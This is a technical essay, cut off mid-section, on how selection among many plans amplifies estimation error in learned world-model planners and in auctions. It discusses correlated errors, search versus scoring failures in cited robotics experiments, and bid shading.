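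Unequal precision can look like a heavy tail to someone who can't tell which plans are unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of plans are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 10, while the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Among 9,000 plans, the largest error averages about 25 and almost always belongs to one of the 90 or so unfamiliar plans. If all the errors followed a single normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation, 1.41, the largest would average about 5.4.

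These plans may also have errors that do not average to zero. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional error, which comes from selecting for noise, from extremal error, which comes from pushing a system into conditions where a learned relationship no longer holds. The optimizer's curse is regressional. A planner that goes beyond the conditions its model covers can make both kinds of error, and thousands of plans may share the same extremal error.

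Bakshi and Bose observed this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The planner used the simulator's true physics, so all the errors came from the scorer, which they had trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. When they trained it on 500 comparisons, a hard search moved the arm into a corner that appeared in none of the recordings, where the scorer gave high scores, and the drawer often stayed shut.

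In a simpler test, they let a scorer choose among random variations of an action proposed by a policy trained on demonstrations. On the drawer task, a single variation had a return of 755, and choosing the best-scoring of 16 reduced this to 530. With a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons, choosing beat a single variation for every number of variations they tried. On another task, opening a window, most states lay outside the recorded data even without search, yet search still improved the result, so poor coverage makes large errors possible but not certain.

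*Search or Scoring?* isolates the effect of the number of options. The researchers ran a fixed set of plans for each task in a simulator, then let a world model choose from random subsets of different sizes. In the block-pushing task, the model's choice from all 900 plans succeeded in 69% of cases, close to the 73% in which at least one plan succeeded. In tasks with a robot arm, 95% of the sets of 30 action sequences contained a success, but the model's choice succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 45% for a random choice. More options raised success from 47% to 63% in the tasks where the model ranked the sequences best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where it ranked them worst. Some contrast like this is almost inevitable when tasks are split by ranking quality, but the experiment shows that extra options alone can lower success.

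Having many options can be a clear advantage when they come from a suitable source. In the simulated maze that Liu and colleagues use, a network trained on recorded behavior proposes plans. Carrying out a single proposal solved 33% or 52% of tasks, depending on whether the network drew it at random. Generating many proposals and choosing among them by the world model's scores solved 87%.

People who draw up a list of projects often do something similar before anyone estimates a value. They leave out proposals that seem absurd or that nobody understands well enough to assess, which removes many options that might otherwise be selected by chance. A planner that samples action sequences at random has no such filter unless its designers add one.

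Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that a crude filter can help. Their rule is to pick a random fraction between 0 and 1, keep that fraction of the options, those with the least noisy estimates, and choose the one with the highest estimate. If half of the options have sufficiently small errors, the chosen option is worth on average at least 1/80 as much as the best one, however many options there are. This guarantee is weak, but choosing the highest estimate from the whole list has none. The rule requires only a ranking of the estimates by noise, not the size of their errors. A planner would therefore need a ranking of plans by how far they lie outside the world model's coverage.

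## Errors that come from one shared model

One world model produces all of a planner's scores, so the errors in those scores are usually correlated. A mistake that raises every score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen, and correlation often reduces the expected disappointment, even though there is no independent estimate to offset the model's mistakes. Shared errors do harm when they affect some plans and not others, or when many decisions rely on the same model.

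### Shared and separate parts

Suppose a company has three plans for developing an oil field, truly worth $50 million, $60 million and $70 million. All three forecasts rely on the same estimate of how much oil the field holds. That estimate is too high and adds $30 million to each forecast, raising them to $80 million, $90 million and $100 million. The company still picks the best plan. Its disappointment is $30 million because the plan is worth that much less than forecast, but its regret is zero because no other plan was worth more.

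Each candidate's error has a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. The two-error bound on regret depends only on the difference between two candidates' errors, so the shared part cancels.

The shared part matters when the company compares its plans with an option that doesn't depend on the oil estimate. If it could sell the field for $85 million, it should sell, but the $100 million forecast leads it to drill and lose $15 million. Similarly, if bidders in an auction all rely on the same optimistic survey, they will all tend to bid too much, and the winner pays for the shared error as well as its own.

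The effect on disappointment is easiest to calculate when every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. If the errors are normal with standard deviation *s*, the shared part has variance *rs*² and each separate part has variance (1 − *r*)*s*². The shared part doesn't affect which candidate wins and averages zero, so only the separate parts contribute to the expected disappointment. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) proves this for any true values. The paper deals with correcting the largest of thousands of estimates in genetic studies, but the result applies to any list of options. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is the value for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

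The table applies this to a million equally good plans whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disappointment | Effective number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 2.43 | about 80 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 10 |

The effective number falls steeply because the largest of *n* independent errors grows so slowly with *n* that even a modest reduction in disappointment is equivalent to removing most of the options.

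Correlation between errors also improves the choice itself when the projects differ in value. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.75 reduces the standard deviation of the part of each error that is not shared to 0.5. Adjacent projects are then two standard deviations apart instead of one. The chance of a correct choice rises from 0.73 to 0.92, the expected disappointment falls from 0.54 to about 0.1, and the expected regret falls from 0.32 to 0.08.

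All these comparisons hold each error's total variance fixed, so a larger shared part means smaller separate parts. If a company instead adds a new shared error to its existing separate ones, its expected disappointment stays the same.

Smith and Winkler also found that positive correlation between estimates reduces disappointment, but that positive correlation between true values increases it. Correlated true values lie closer together, which gives the errors more influence over which option comes first. The two effects can be combined in one formula. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and *q* is the correlation between true values, the expected disappointment is

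*m*(1 − *r*)/√(2 − *q* − *r*),

where *m* is the average maximum of the same number of independent standard normal errors. With ten options and no correlation, this gives 1.09. It gives 1.26 if only the true values have a correlation of 0.5, 0.63 if only the errors do, and 0.77 if both do. A planner's candidates probably have both kinds of correlation, because similar plans tend to have similar results as well as similar errors.

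### Shared errors in predicted states

When a planner computes its scores from predicted states, an error that is the same in every state may not be the same in every score. Suppose a robot has to push a block to the 10-centimeter mark. Plan A would leave it at 9 centimeters and plan B at 12, so A is better. If the model predicts every position 2 centimeters too low, it predicts 7 for A and 10 for B, and the planner chooses B.

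Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured the shared and separate parts of the prediction error in learned world models. From each starting state, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator and compared the resulting states with the model's predictions. The shared part was the average error over all 300 candidates, and the separate part was each candidate's deviation from that average. They used 256 starting states in each of four tasks, with four kinds of world model.

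The shared part made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14, correcting only the separate part led to better rankings and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared part did not lead to clearly better choices in any of the 16. However, in another experiment with LeWorldModel, where the researchers carried out the average of the selected plans, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. A shared error in predicted states can therefore matter less than its size suggests, but it isn't always harmless.

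The size of the shared part also depends on which plans the researchers compare. The 300 candidates came from the last round of a search, so they probably resembled one another. When Min and colleagues tested the same kinds of model on sets of four sequences, sampled differently, the separate part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. This fits the idea that similar plans share more of their error, although the two tests differed in other ways.

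### Regions of overrated plans

Two plans that differ only slightly in steering take a car through nearly the same states, so the model's errors are probably nearly the same for both. Plans that lead to different streets may share little error. Overrated plans therefore tend to form whole regions of the plan space.

Correlation only within groups of plans reduces a planner's expected disappointment much less than equal correlation across all plans. Suppose a planner scores 9,000 equally good plans whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the expected disappointment is 1.21, about the same as for five or six independent plans. If the plans instead form 100 groups of 90, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between groups, the expected disappointment is about 3.2. That is about the same as for 800 independent plans and not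 far below the 3.83 for 9,000. A group's shared error cancels when the planner compares plans within the group, but it helps determine which group the chosen plan comes from.

The top plans will mostly come from the few most overrated groups, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is good. A planner that averages its 30 best plans might seem to cancel their errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the variance of the average of *k* equally correlated errors as

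*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

For 30 plans chosen in advance, with *s* = 1, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.18 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.95 if their correlation is 0.9. (The error of an averaged plan may differ from the average of the plans' errors, but the two should be close when the plans are very similar.) Choosing the 30 for their high scores makes this worse, because their errors then no longer average zero.

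A model can also underrate a region. Wang and colleagues trained one model for their grid task on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. The model used a number to represent whether the agent was carrying the key, and the door opened only if that number reached 0.5. When the agent picked up the key, the model predicted only 0.19. Every plan that crossed the wall therefore scored as if the goal were unreachable, and the agent never reached it. Planning with other models that had the same total error succeeded 97% of the time. The planner already scored every possible action sequence up to its search depth, so drawing more samples at that depth could not have helped.

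### Counting plans that are really different

When errors are correlated locally, the effective number of alternatives depends on how many plans have substantially different errors. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, a survey of Michel Talagrand's work by Guédon and Prochno (2024), describes a mathematical method for counting such plans.

The method defines the distance between two plans as the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the distance is √(2(1 − ρ)). Two plans are 1.41 apart if their errors are uncorrelated, 0.45 apart if the correlation is 0.9, and 0 apart if the errors are identical, however different their actions look. An error shared by every plan does not affect these distances.

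For normal errors that average zero, increasing the distance between every pair of plans can't reduce the expected maximum error. Positive correlation shortens the distances between equally precise scores. If the plans are also equally good, the expected disappointment under any pattern of positive correlation is therefore no higher than it would be with independent errors.

The covering number *N*(ε) is the smallest number of plans such that every plan lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. In the example with 100 groups, one plan from each group is enough at ε = 0.45, so *N*(0.45) is 100. When ε is below about 0.447, no plan lies within ε of another, so *N*(ε) is 9,000.

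Covering numbers give a lower and an upper bound on the expected largest error:

*c*ε√(log₂ *N*(ε)) ≤ expected largest error ≤ *C* ∫ √(log₂ *N*(ε)) dε.

Here *c* and *C* are constants that don't depend on the plans. The lower bound holds for every ε, so we can use the ε that makes it largest. It holds because a set with many widely separated plans must contain some large errors. The integral in the upper bound runs over all distances from zero upward, so it adds up differences at every scale, from distant regions to near neighbors. The two bounds can be far apart, but Talagrand proved in 1985 that a refined version of this method gives upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor.

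*The majorizing measure approach to the sample boundedness* (2012) gives a related lower bound on the expected largest error when plans form regions that are far enough apart relative to their size. The bound is the sum of a term that grows with the number of regions and the smallest expected maximum error within any region. The example with 100 groups has the same structure. Differences between groups contribute about 2.4 of the expected disappointment of 3.2, and differences within groups contribute the remaining 0.8.

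Coverings also explain how expected disappointment can be finite even with a continuum of plans. Suppose a plan is a single steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees, and errors are nearly the same for angles within 2.5 degrees of each other. Twelve angles, spaced 5 degrees apart, cover the whole range, so scoring 12,000 angles instead of 12 adds little to the largest error.

Longer plans have much larger covering numbers. If a plan contains ten such angles and the error varies with each of them in the same way, a similar covering needs 12¹⁰ plans, or about 62 billion. Nine thousand plans drawn evenly from this space would mostly have unrelated errors. A cross-entropy planner concentrates its samples, so its effective number of alternatives is probably much lower than 9,000. Its choice can still be unsafe, because a search that moves toward high scores may also move toward large errors.

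### Many decisions with one model

When a company or planner makes many decisions, sharing one model also reduces how much overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose a company carries out 100 projects, and each forecast has an error with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and by the same variance formula the average error has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is about $7.1 million, and the standard deviation of the portfolio's total error rises from $100 million to about $710 million.

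Correlation between errors thus reduces the disappointment from selection but makes the average error more uncertain. When a company chooses one of 100 equally good projects, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected disappointment from 2.51 to 1.77 standard deviations, the same as with 16 independent projects. When it carries out all 100, the same correlation makes the average error as uncertain as that of about two independent projects. Adding more projects hardly helps, because the standard deviation of the average can't fall below √*r* times that of a single error, where *r* is the correlation.

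A planner can repeat an error much faster than a company can. The car described earlier makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, all with the same model. If the model overestimates how well late braking works on wet roads, looking at the road again doesn't remove the error, so the car may brake late at every wet junction. Arbuzov describes a similar effect in hiring, where an interviewer who sees all of an employer's applicants biases every hire in the same direction. If a manufacturer installs one world model in 1,000 cars, the errors are correlated across all of them.

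The agent in Wang and colleagues' grid replanned after every move. It had 60 moves to reach a goal that an ideal agent reaches in 11 to 13, but the same error about the key kept it circling on the wrong side of the wall. Models trained on more balanced data did much better but could still send the agent in circles unless the researchers injected noise. Wang and colleagues explain that a learned model's errors are correlated from one imagined step to the next, while random noise tends to average out over the many futures the planner compares. Replanning with the same model doesn't average out its errors, and a second world model would help only where its errors differ from the first one's.

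## What happens when the chosen plans are carried out

Unlike an analyst choosing from a list of projects, a planner creates new options as it searches, guided by the world model's scores. Researchers with a simulator can carry out the new plans to find out whether they are better or only score higher.

### The two parts of a rising score

A plan's score is its true value plus its error. Liu and colleagues point out that the slope a gradient search follows splits in the same way:

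slope of the score = slope of the true value + slope of the error.

The planner can compute only the sum, so it can't distinguish small changes to the actions that improve the plan from those that only make it more overrated.

Suppose a plan is a single number *a*, its true value is 4*a* − *a*², and its error is 2*a*. Its score is the sum of the two, 6*a* − *a*². A search that starts at *a* = 0 improves the plan until *a* = 2, where the true value peaks at 4 and the score is 8. But the score keeps rising until *a* = 3, where it is 9, because the error grows from 4 to 6 while the true value falls only from 4 to 3.

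A world model can be accurate enough to choose between plans but not to guide a search for new ones, because even a small error can have a steep slope. Suppose the error is instead a ripple, 0.1 × sin(50*a*), which is never larger than 0.1. If the planner chose from a fixed list, the two-error bound would limit its regret to 0.2. But the ripple's slope reaches 5, while the slope of the true value is at most 4, so a gradient search that starts at *a* = 0 and takes small steps stops on the first ripple, near *a* = 0.05, where the true value is about 0.2 instead of 4.

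The cross-entropy method doesn't compute slopes, but errors also affect its search, because the plans it keeps in each round tend to have above-average errors as well as above-average true values.

### Ninety gradient steps in a maze

Liu and colleagues measured how much of a rising score was real in their simulated maze, where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. The planner they examined, H-JEPA, works at three time scales. Its upper levels choose subgoals, and its lowest level searches for movements that lead to the next subgoal. At 720 points in the robot's walks, the researchers took the plan that the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. They carried out its first five or ten movements and compared the robot's distance from the subgoal with the distance that the model had predicted. (These are squared distances in the model's internal representation.)

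The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the overestimate, here the actual distance minus the predicted one, grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Over the 90 steps, the score improved by about 10, of which 1.9 was real improvement and 8.1 was error.

The planner optimized longer sequences of movements than the researchers carried out, so some plans may have given up early progress for later gains. That could explain part of the stall in the actual distance. It can't explain the growing overestimate, because the predicted and actual distances refer to the same movements.

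The researchers then tested whether the same model, without retraining, could rank plans from different sources. At each of 300 points, they took eight plans from each of three sources and carried out all of them from the same state. The sources were recorded behavior that had started from similar states, the network mentioned earlier that proposes movements toward a given goal, and the gradient search, run eight times.

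| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation of predicted and actual distance | How often the model picked the best plan | Actual distance for the model's pick | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behavior | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

A random pick would be the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of its own search results was no better than chance. This is partly to be expected from any search, because each of the eight plans had already won a search, so their scores were probably close together and hard to rank. But close scores don't explain why the model's average overestimate was about nine times as large for these plans as for recorded behavior.

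The search's plans still ended much closer to the subgoal than the recorded plans, which the model ranked best but which nobody had selected with the goal in mind. The proposal network did slightly better than the search without using gradients. When the model chose among 100 of the network's proposals at the original 720 points, the average distance was 20.2, lower than the search achieved after any number of steps.

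Starting the search from more random sequences didn't help either. H-JEPA solved an average of 72% of 50 maze tasks over three runs, and 92% of the tasks in at least one run. With five times as many starting sequences at the lowest level, the average was 70%. Subgoals lay inside a wall 2.3% of the time in failed runs, against 0.9% in successful runs. The robot can't reach such a subgoal, but the model can still give it a good score.

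A short search from a good starting point did help. When the researchers started the search from the proposal network's plans and penalized moving far from them, two gradient steps raised success from 84% to 94.7%. Success was 91.3% after 10 steps and 90.7% after 20. That decline is only five or six episodes out of 150, so it may be chance, but the extra steps did not improve success.

### Plans never tried and plans overrated

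A planner may fail because it never tried a good plan or because it scored a bad one too highly. *Search or Scoring?* separates these cases by using tasks with a known solution. The researchers took a short stretch of a recorded demonstration and set its final situation as the goal, so the recorded actions solved the task. Whenever the planner failed, they scored those actions with the planner's own world model. If the actions scored higher than every candidate the planner had tried, the paper calls it a search failure, because the planner would have chosen them if it had tried them. If some candidate scored at least as high, the paper calls it a scoring failure.

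| Task | World model | Failed tasks | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into position) | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall (reaching a goal through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld (tasks for a robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (a simulated kitchen) | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
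| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

The researchers checked the PushT result by brute force. In a separate set of 64 tasks, they carried out 900 of the planner's 9,000 candidate plans for each task. The planner had failed 20 tasks, and at least one of the 900 plans succeeded in only 3 of those. In the other 17, the known solution scored higher than all 900. Choosing better among those candidates would have rescued at most 3 tasks, while a search that found the known solution would have rescued 17.

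On Metaworld, the search easily found plans with high scores, but the scores were wrong. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The researchers compared the predicted distance from the goal, which determines a plan's score, with the distance in the state that the simulator actually reached. Given one successful plan and one failed plan, the successful one had the smaller actual distance with probability 0.94. With predicted distances, the probability was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The distance measure was therefore sound, and the errors came from the predictions. The median known solution had an actual distance of 0 but a predicted distance of 0.58. The best-scoring candidate had a predicted distance of 0.32 and an actual distance of 0.63.

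The search partly explains the figure of 0.54, because it had selected many of the plans in the comparison for their small predicted distances. But the model did little better with plans that no search had selected, such as the sets of 30 action sequences described earlier.

The researchers confirmed that the failure labels were meaningful by adding 100 recorded action sequences to the planner's final candidates and having the model select among them as before. On PushT, this raised success from 62 to 78 tasks with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 rescued tasks had been labeled search failures, and none of the 10 scoring failures was rescued. On Metaworld, the model ranked an added sequence first in only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM.

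Whether a failure is labeled a search failure or a scoring failure depends on the model and the goal as well as the task. When the PushT goal was moved twice as far away, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, up from 3 of 20. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 were still search failures.

### Four times as much search

If a planner fails because it never tries the right plan, a larger search should help. *Search or Scoring?* tested this by letting the planner draw four times as many candidates. On PushT, the larger search solved 70 tasks with either model, compared with 62 before for DINO-WM and 68 for JEPA-WM. Tasks with larger improvements in predicted distance also tended to have larger improvements in actual distance, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for one model and 0.24 for the other.

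On Metaworld, the larger search reduced the predicted distance in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but these reductions were almost uncorrelated with improvements in the outcome (−0.10 and −0.02). Success fell from 45 to 43 tasks with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, but both changes could be due to chance. The extra search was therefore mostly wasted, though the experiment doesn't show that it did harm.

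Searching less did not help either. In 28 other Metaworld tasks, the researchers cut the number of candidates per round from 300 to 60 and then to 30. With DINO-WM, successes fell from 13 to 9 and stayed at 9. With JEPA-WM, they fell from 11 to 8. Every failure was still a scoring failure. Even the smallest search, with 450 scores per decision, found plans that scored at least as high under the model as the known solution.

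### Averaging demonstrations without the model

If a model's choices are little better than random, a planner might do better without them. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, *Search or Scoring?* retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences in which the robot's hand started and ended in positions most similar to the task's. Carrying out the average of those sequences, without using the world model, solved 127 tasks. Letting the model choose one of the 30 solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM, and starting a full search from the 30 solved 92 and 89, respectively. Choosing the sequence with the smallest actual distance would have solved about 80% of the tasks.

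The comparison makes the average look somewhat better than it is. The lookup uses the hand's target position, and without it the average solved only 13 tasks. Much of the average's lead over the full search also came from tasks in which the search had put the object in the right place but not the hand. Judged on the object alone, the average still beat the sequence the model chose from the same 30. With DINO-WM, the average succeeded in 33 tasks where the chosen sequence failed, and the reverse happened in 3.

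Averaging does badly where the path must be precise. On PushT it solved 44 of 96 tasks, compared with about 80 for a search started from recorded sequences. On Wall it solved 3 of 64, compared with 59 for the search. The recorded agents went through the door at different times, so the average of their sequences often missed the door.

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed only the model in PushT, making it worse by storing the numbers in its prediction network with fewer and fewer bits. The table shows the share of failures in 32 tasks that were scoring failures, and the number of successes in 96 new tasks when a search started from recorded sequences. Averaging, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 of the 96 at every bit level.

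| Precision | DINO-WM: scoring failures | DINO-WM: successes with search | JEPA-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: successes with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

On the same task, the same search went from far better than averaging to far worse as the model deteriorated. It fell behind averaging only after most failures had come to be labelled scoring failures. At 6 bits, four in five of DINO-WM's failures were already scoring failures, yet the search still solved slightly more tasks than averaging did. The labels cover only the failures, and a planner that mostly succeeds can lose more successes by giving up its search.

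### Blaming the planner or the model

Developers usually compare world models by how often a planner succeeds with them, but that success rate also depends on the quality of the planner. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the two effects. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, scores and computing budget, and search error as the rest of the failure rate. Nobody can test every planner, but testing a better one puts a bound on both errors. If one planner fails in 10% of episodes and another fails in 4% within the same limits, model error is at most 4% and the first planner's search error is at least 6%.

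Yin and colleagues found a better planner by examining how the world models process actions. DINO-WM, for example, takes in five actions at a time. Its standard planner draws each of the five at random separately, so they partly cancel out and their average varies only about half as much as in the training data. The new planner draws one action and repeats it five times. Across three world models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, although both planners evaluated the same number of plans. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore due to search error, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. The bound was 74% for the two navigation tasks and 34% for PushT.

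The search error in this bound is broader than the search failures in *Search or Scoring?*, because it includes any mistake that another planner might have avoided with the same model. This covers both missing a good plan and returning an overrated one after searching situations that the model misjudges. The known-solution test checks whether the model scores a good plan above the ones the planner tried, so a failure that counts as search error here can be a scoring failure by that test.

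The study also caught a planner returning overrated plans. The standard planner carries out the average of its best candidates, but an alternative called NG carries out the single candidate with the best score. Repeating each action five times helped NG on the navigation tasks but reduced its successes on PushT from 52 to 34 out of 96. The researchers examined 24 of these PushT episodes:

| Planner, with repeated actions | Movements outside the training range | Median predicted distance | Median actual distance | Successes |
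|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out an average of the best candidates | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 of 24 |
| Carries out the single best candidate | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 of 24 |

Five identical actions add up to a large movement, and nothing in PushT limits how far the pusher can go. The single best candidate often involved movements larger than any in the training data, and it ended up about four times as far from the goal as predicted. Averaging the best candidates kept movements within the range of the training data. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

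### Similar overestimates from different planners

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no sign that a stronger search produces more overrated plans, as it should if it exploits a model's errors more. In his experiments, a simulated robot moves around a floor and collects a reward each time it reaches a goal, and an episode ends if it touches a hazard. Successive convexification, a gradient-based method, replaces the planning problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the current plan, solves that exactly, and repeats from the new plan. Younger compared it with two planners that randomly sample up to 120,000 sequences per round.

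All the planners overestimated the reward they would collect, and by nearly the same amount. The overestimate was 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 for 20 steps, and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30. Successive convexification on its own overestimated slightly more than the others at the two longer horizons. When it started from a sampled plan, it overestimated no more than sampling did.

This is evidence against the idea that gradients always lead a planner to more overrated plans, but several features of the experiment make such an effect hard to see. The scores include an estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon, which Younger trained to lean toward the better outcomes in the data. He expected this alone to cause an overestimate, which would be much the same for every planner. The robot also made a new plan at every step, so he was comparing each plan's forecast with what the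 robot earned by following a series of plans. Finally, he used only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that there was enough later reward to count. This leaves out the plans made shortly before the robot hit a hazard, which are the most likely to have been badly overrated.

His comparison of small and large searches is more direct. With 128 times as many sequences per round, one sampling planner's average reward on the easier task rose from 0.87 to 1.15, and the share of its episodes that ended at a hazard went from 23% to 24%. The other planner's reward fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its share of episodes ending at a hazard rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners earned more reward with little change in safety. The much larger search thus brought modest gains in three of the four cases and possibly some harm in the other.

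### When extra search does harm

Extra search does harm when it raises the error of the chosen plan more than it raises the score. The plan's true value then falls by the difference, as it did between *a* = 2 and *a* = 3 in the first example. This is more likely when the planner already has a good plan, because there is less true value left to gain. In one task that Liu and colleagues tested, moving a cube with a robot arm, a single plan from their proposal network solved every episode, while H-JEPA's long gradient search solved about half.

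How far a search reaches can matter more than how many plans it scores. On Metaworld, scoring a tenth as many candidates didn't remove the overrated plans, and scoring four times as many added little harm. On PushT, NG did much worse when its candidates began to leave the training range, even though it scored no more of them than before. When candidates are fixed in advance, adding more of them often just stops helping. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, choices based on real outcomes kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while choices based on predictions leveled off.

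The clearest evidence that the range of actions in the training data decides whether search helps comes from an experiment that changed the data and kept the search the same. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, trained a small model on 206 demonstrations of PushT, a block-pushing task. One part of the model imitated the demonstrator and another predicted the results of actions. With imitation alone, the block covered 72% of the target area on average. This fell to 44% when Pandya added a search that scored 256 variations of the imitated plan and carried out the first action of the highest-scoring one. The demonstrations contained only actions that the demonstrator had chosen, so the model had little basis for predicting the results of others.

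Pandya next trained the model on the demonstrations plus about 48,000 simulated steps in which random noise had altered the demonstrator's actions. Imitation alone still covered 71%, but the same search now raised coverage to 78%. The search helped even though the chosen plans were still overrated, with predicted progress averaging 10.9 pixels and actual progress 1.2.

A further test replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, separately for scoring and for proposing. Using the simulator to score the variations increased the covered area by 12 percentage points. Using it to supply the predicted states from which the imitator made its proposals produced no detectable gain. Even with the simulator in place of the learned model, however, a search that started from its own previous plan covered only 49% of the target, compared with 90% when it started from the imitator's proposals.

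## Bid shading and discounts on a planner's scores

A bidder can guard against the winner's curse by bidding below its own estimate. A planner could similarly mark down its scores. But marking them all down equally rarely changes what the planner does. Larger discounts on some scores help only if the planner has a way to identify which scores are unreliable.

### What the winner should subtract

Suppose an item is worth *V* to every bidder. Each of *N* bidders receives an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between *V* − *w* and *V* + *w*, so no estimate is off by more than *w*. On average, *N* random points divide this range into *N* + 1 equal gaps, each 2*w*/(*N* + 1) wide. The highest estimate lies one gap below the top, so its average is

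*V* + *w* − 2*w*/(*N* + 1) = *V* + *w*(*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1).

The highest of four estimates is therefore too high by 0.6*w* on average, and the highest of seven by 0.75*w*. If estimates can be off by up to $10 million, these overestimates average $6 million and $7.5 million.

A bidder sees only its own estimate, but it can work out how much too high that estimate is likely to be if it wins. If it wins because its estimate is the highest of the *N* estimates, the item is worth *w*(*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) less than that estimate on average, unless the estimate lies near the edge of the possible values. Thaler quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell as saying that a company that wins against 50 others should feel "ill". With 51 bidders, the formula gives 0.96*w*, which is close to the largest possible error, *w*.

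A bidder that subtracted only this allowance would, on average, pay what the item is worth and break even. To make a profit it must bid lower still, by an amount that depends on its rivals. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, economists look for an equilibrium, in which no bidder could gain by changing its strategy alone. Here the equilibrium bid is about *w* below the bidder's estimate. Of that, *w*(*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) is the allowance for what winning reveals, and the other 2*w*/(*N* + 1) is the winner's expected profit.

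With four bidders, the allowance is 0.6*w* and the profit margin is 0.4*w*. With seven, they are 0.75*w* and 0.25*w*. In this design, the increase in the allowance and the decrease in the profit margin cancel almost exactly as bidders are added. Equilibrium bids still fall slightly because of a small extra term for estimates near the bottom of the range.

### Bidders who subtract too little

Kagel and Levin ran laboratory auctions of this kind, in which the participants knew the value of *w*. According to Thaler, groups of three to five bidders earned 65.1% of the equilibrium profit. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, although the equilibrium predicted a profit of $4.68. Participants bid more aggressively in the larger groups, where they should have been slightly more cautious. A later experiment by Kagel, Levin and Harstad gave similar results when the winner paid the second-highest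 bid.

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested whether the number of rivals affected students' bids in auctions of coins and paper clips. They told the students how many people they were bidding against, in groups of 4 to 26. Each additional bidder lowered the average bid by about one cent, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had expected this because people overlook what winning would reveal about an item's value and think they must bid higher to beat a large field.

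Oil companies may have made the same mistake. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated how much each of 18 companies and consortia that bid in the Gulf of Mexico would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a single factor while its rivals' bids stayed the same. The most profitable factor was below 1 for 12 of the 18. The median was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15. The calculation uses outcomes that nobody knew at the time, so luck also affects the results. If each company's best factor were equally likely to fall above or below 1, independently of the others, 12 or more would fall below it about 12% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

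A company that multiplies all its bids by 0.68 still bids most for the same tract. The reduction helps because its rivals' bids don't change. The company loses some tracts that it would have won only by overestimating their value, and it pays less for the tracts it still wins.

### What rivals reveal

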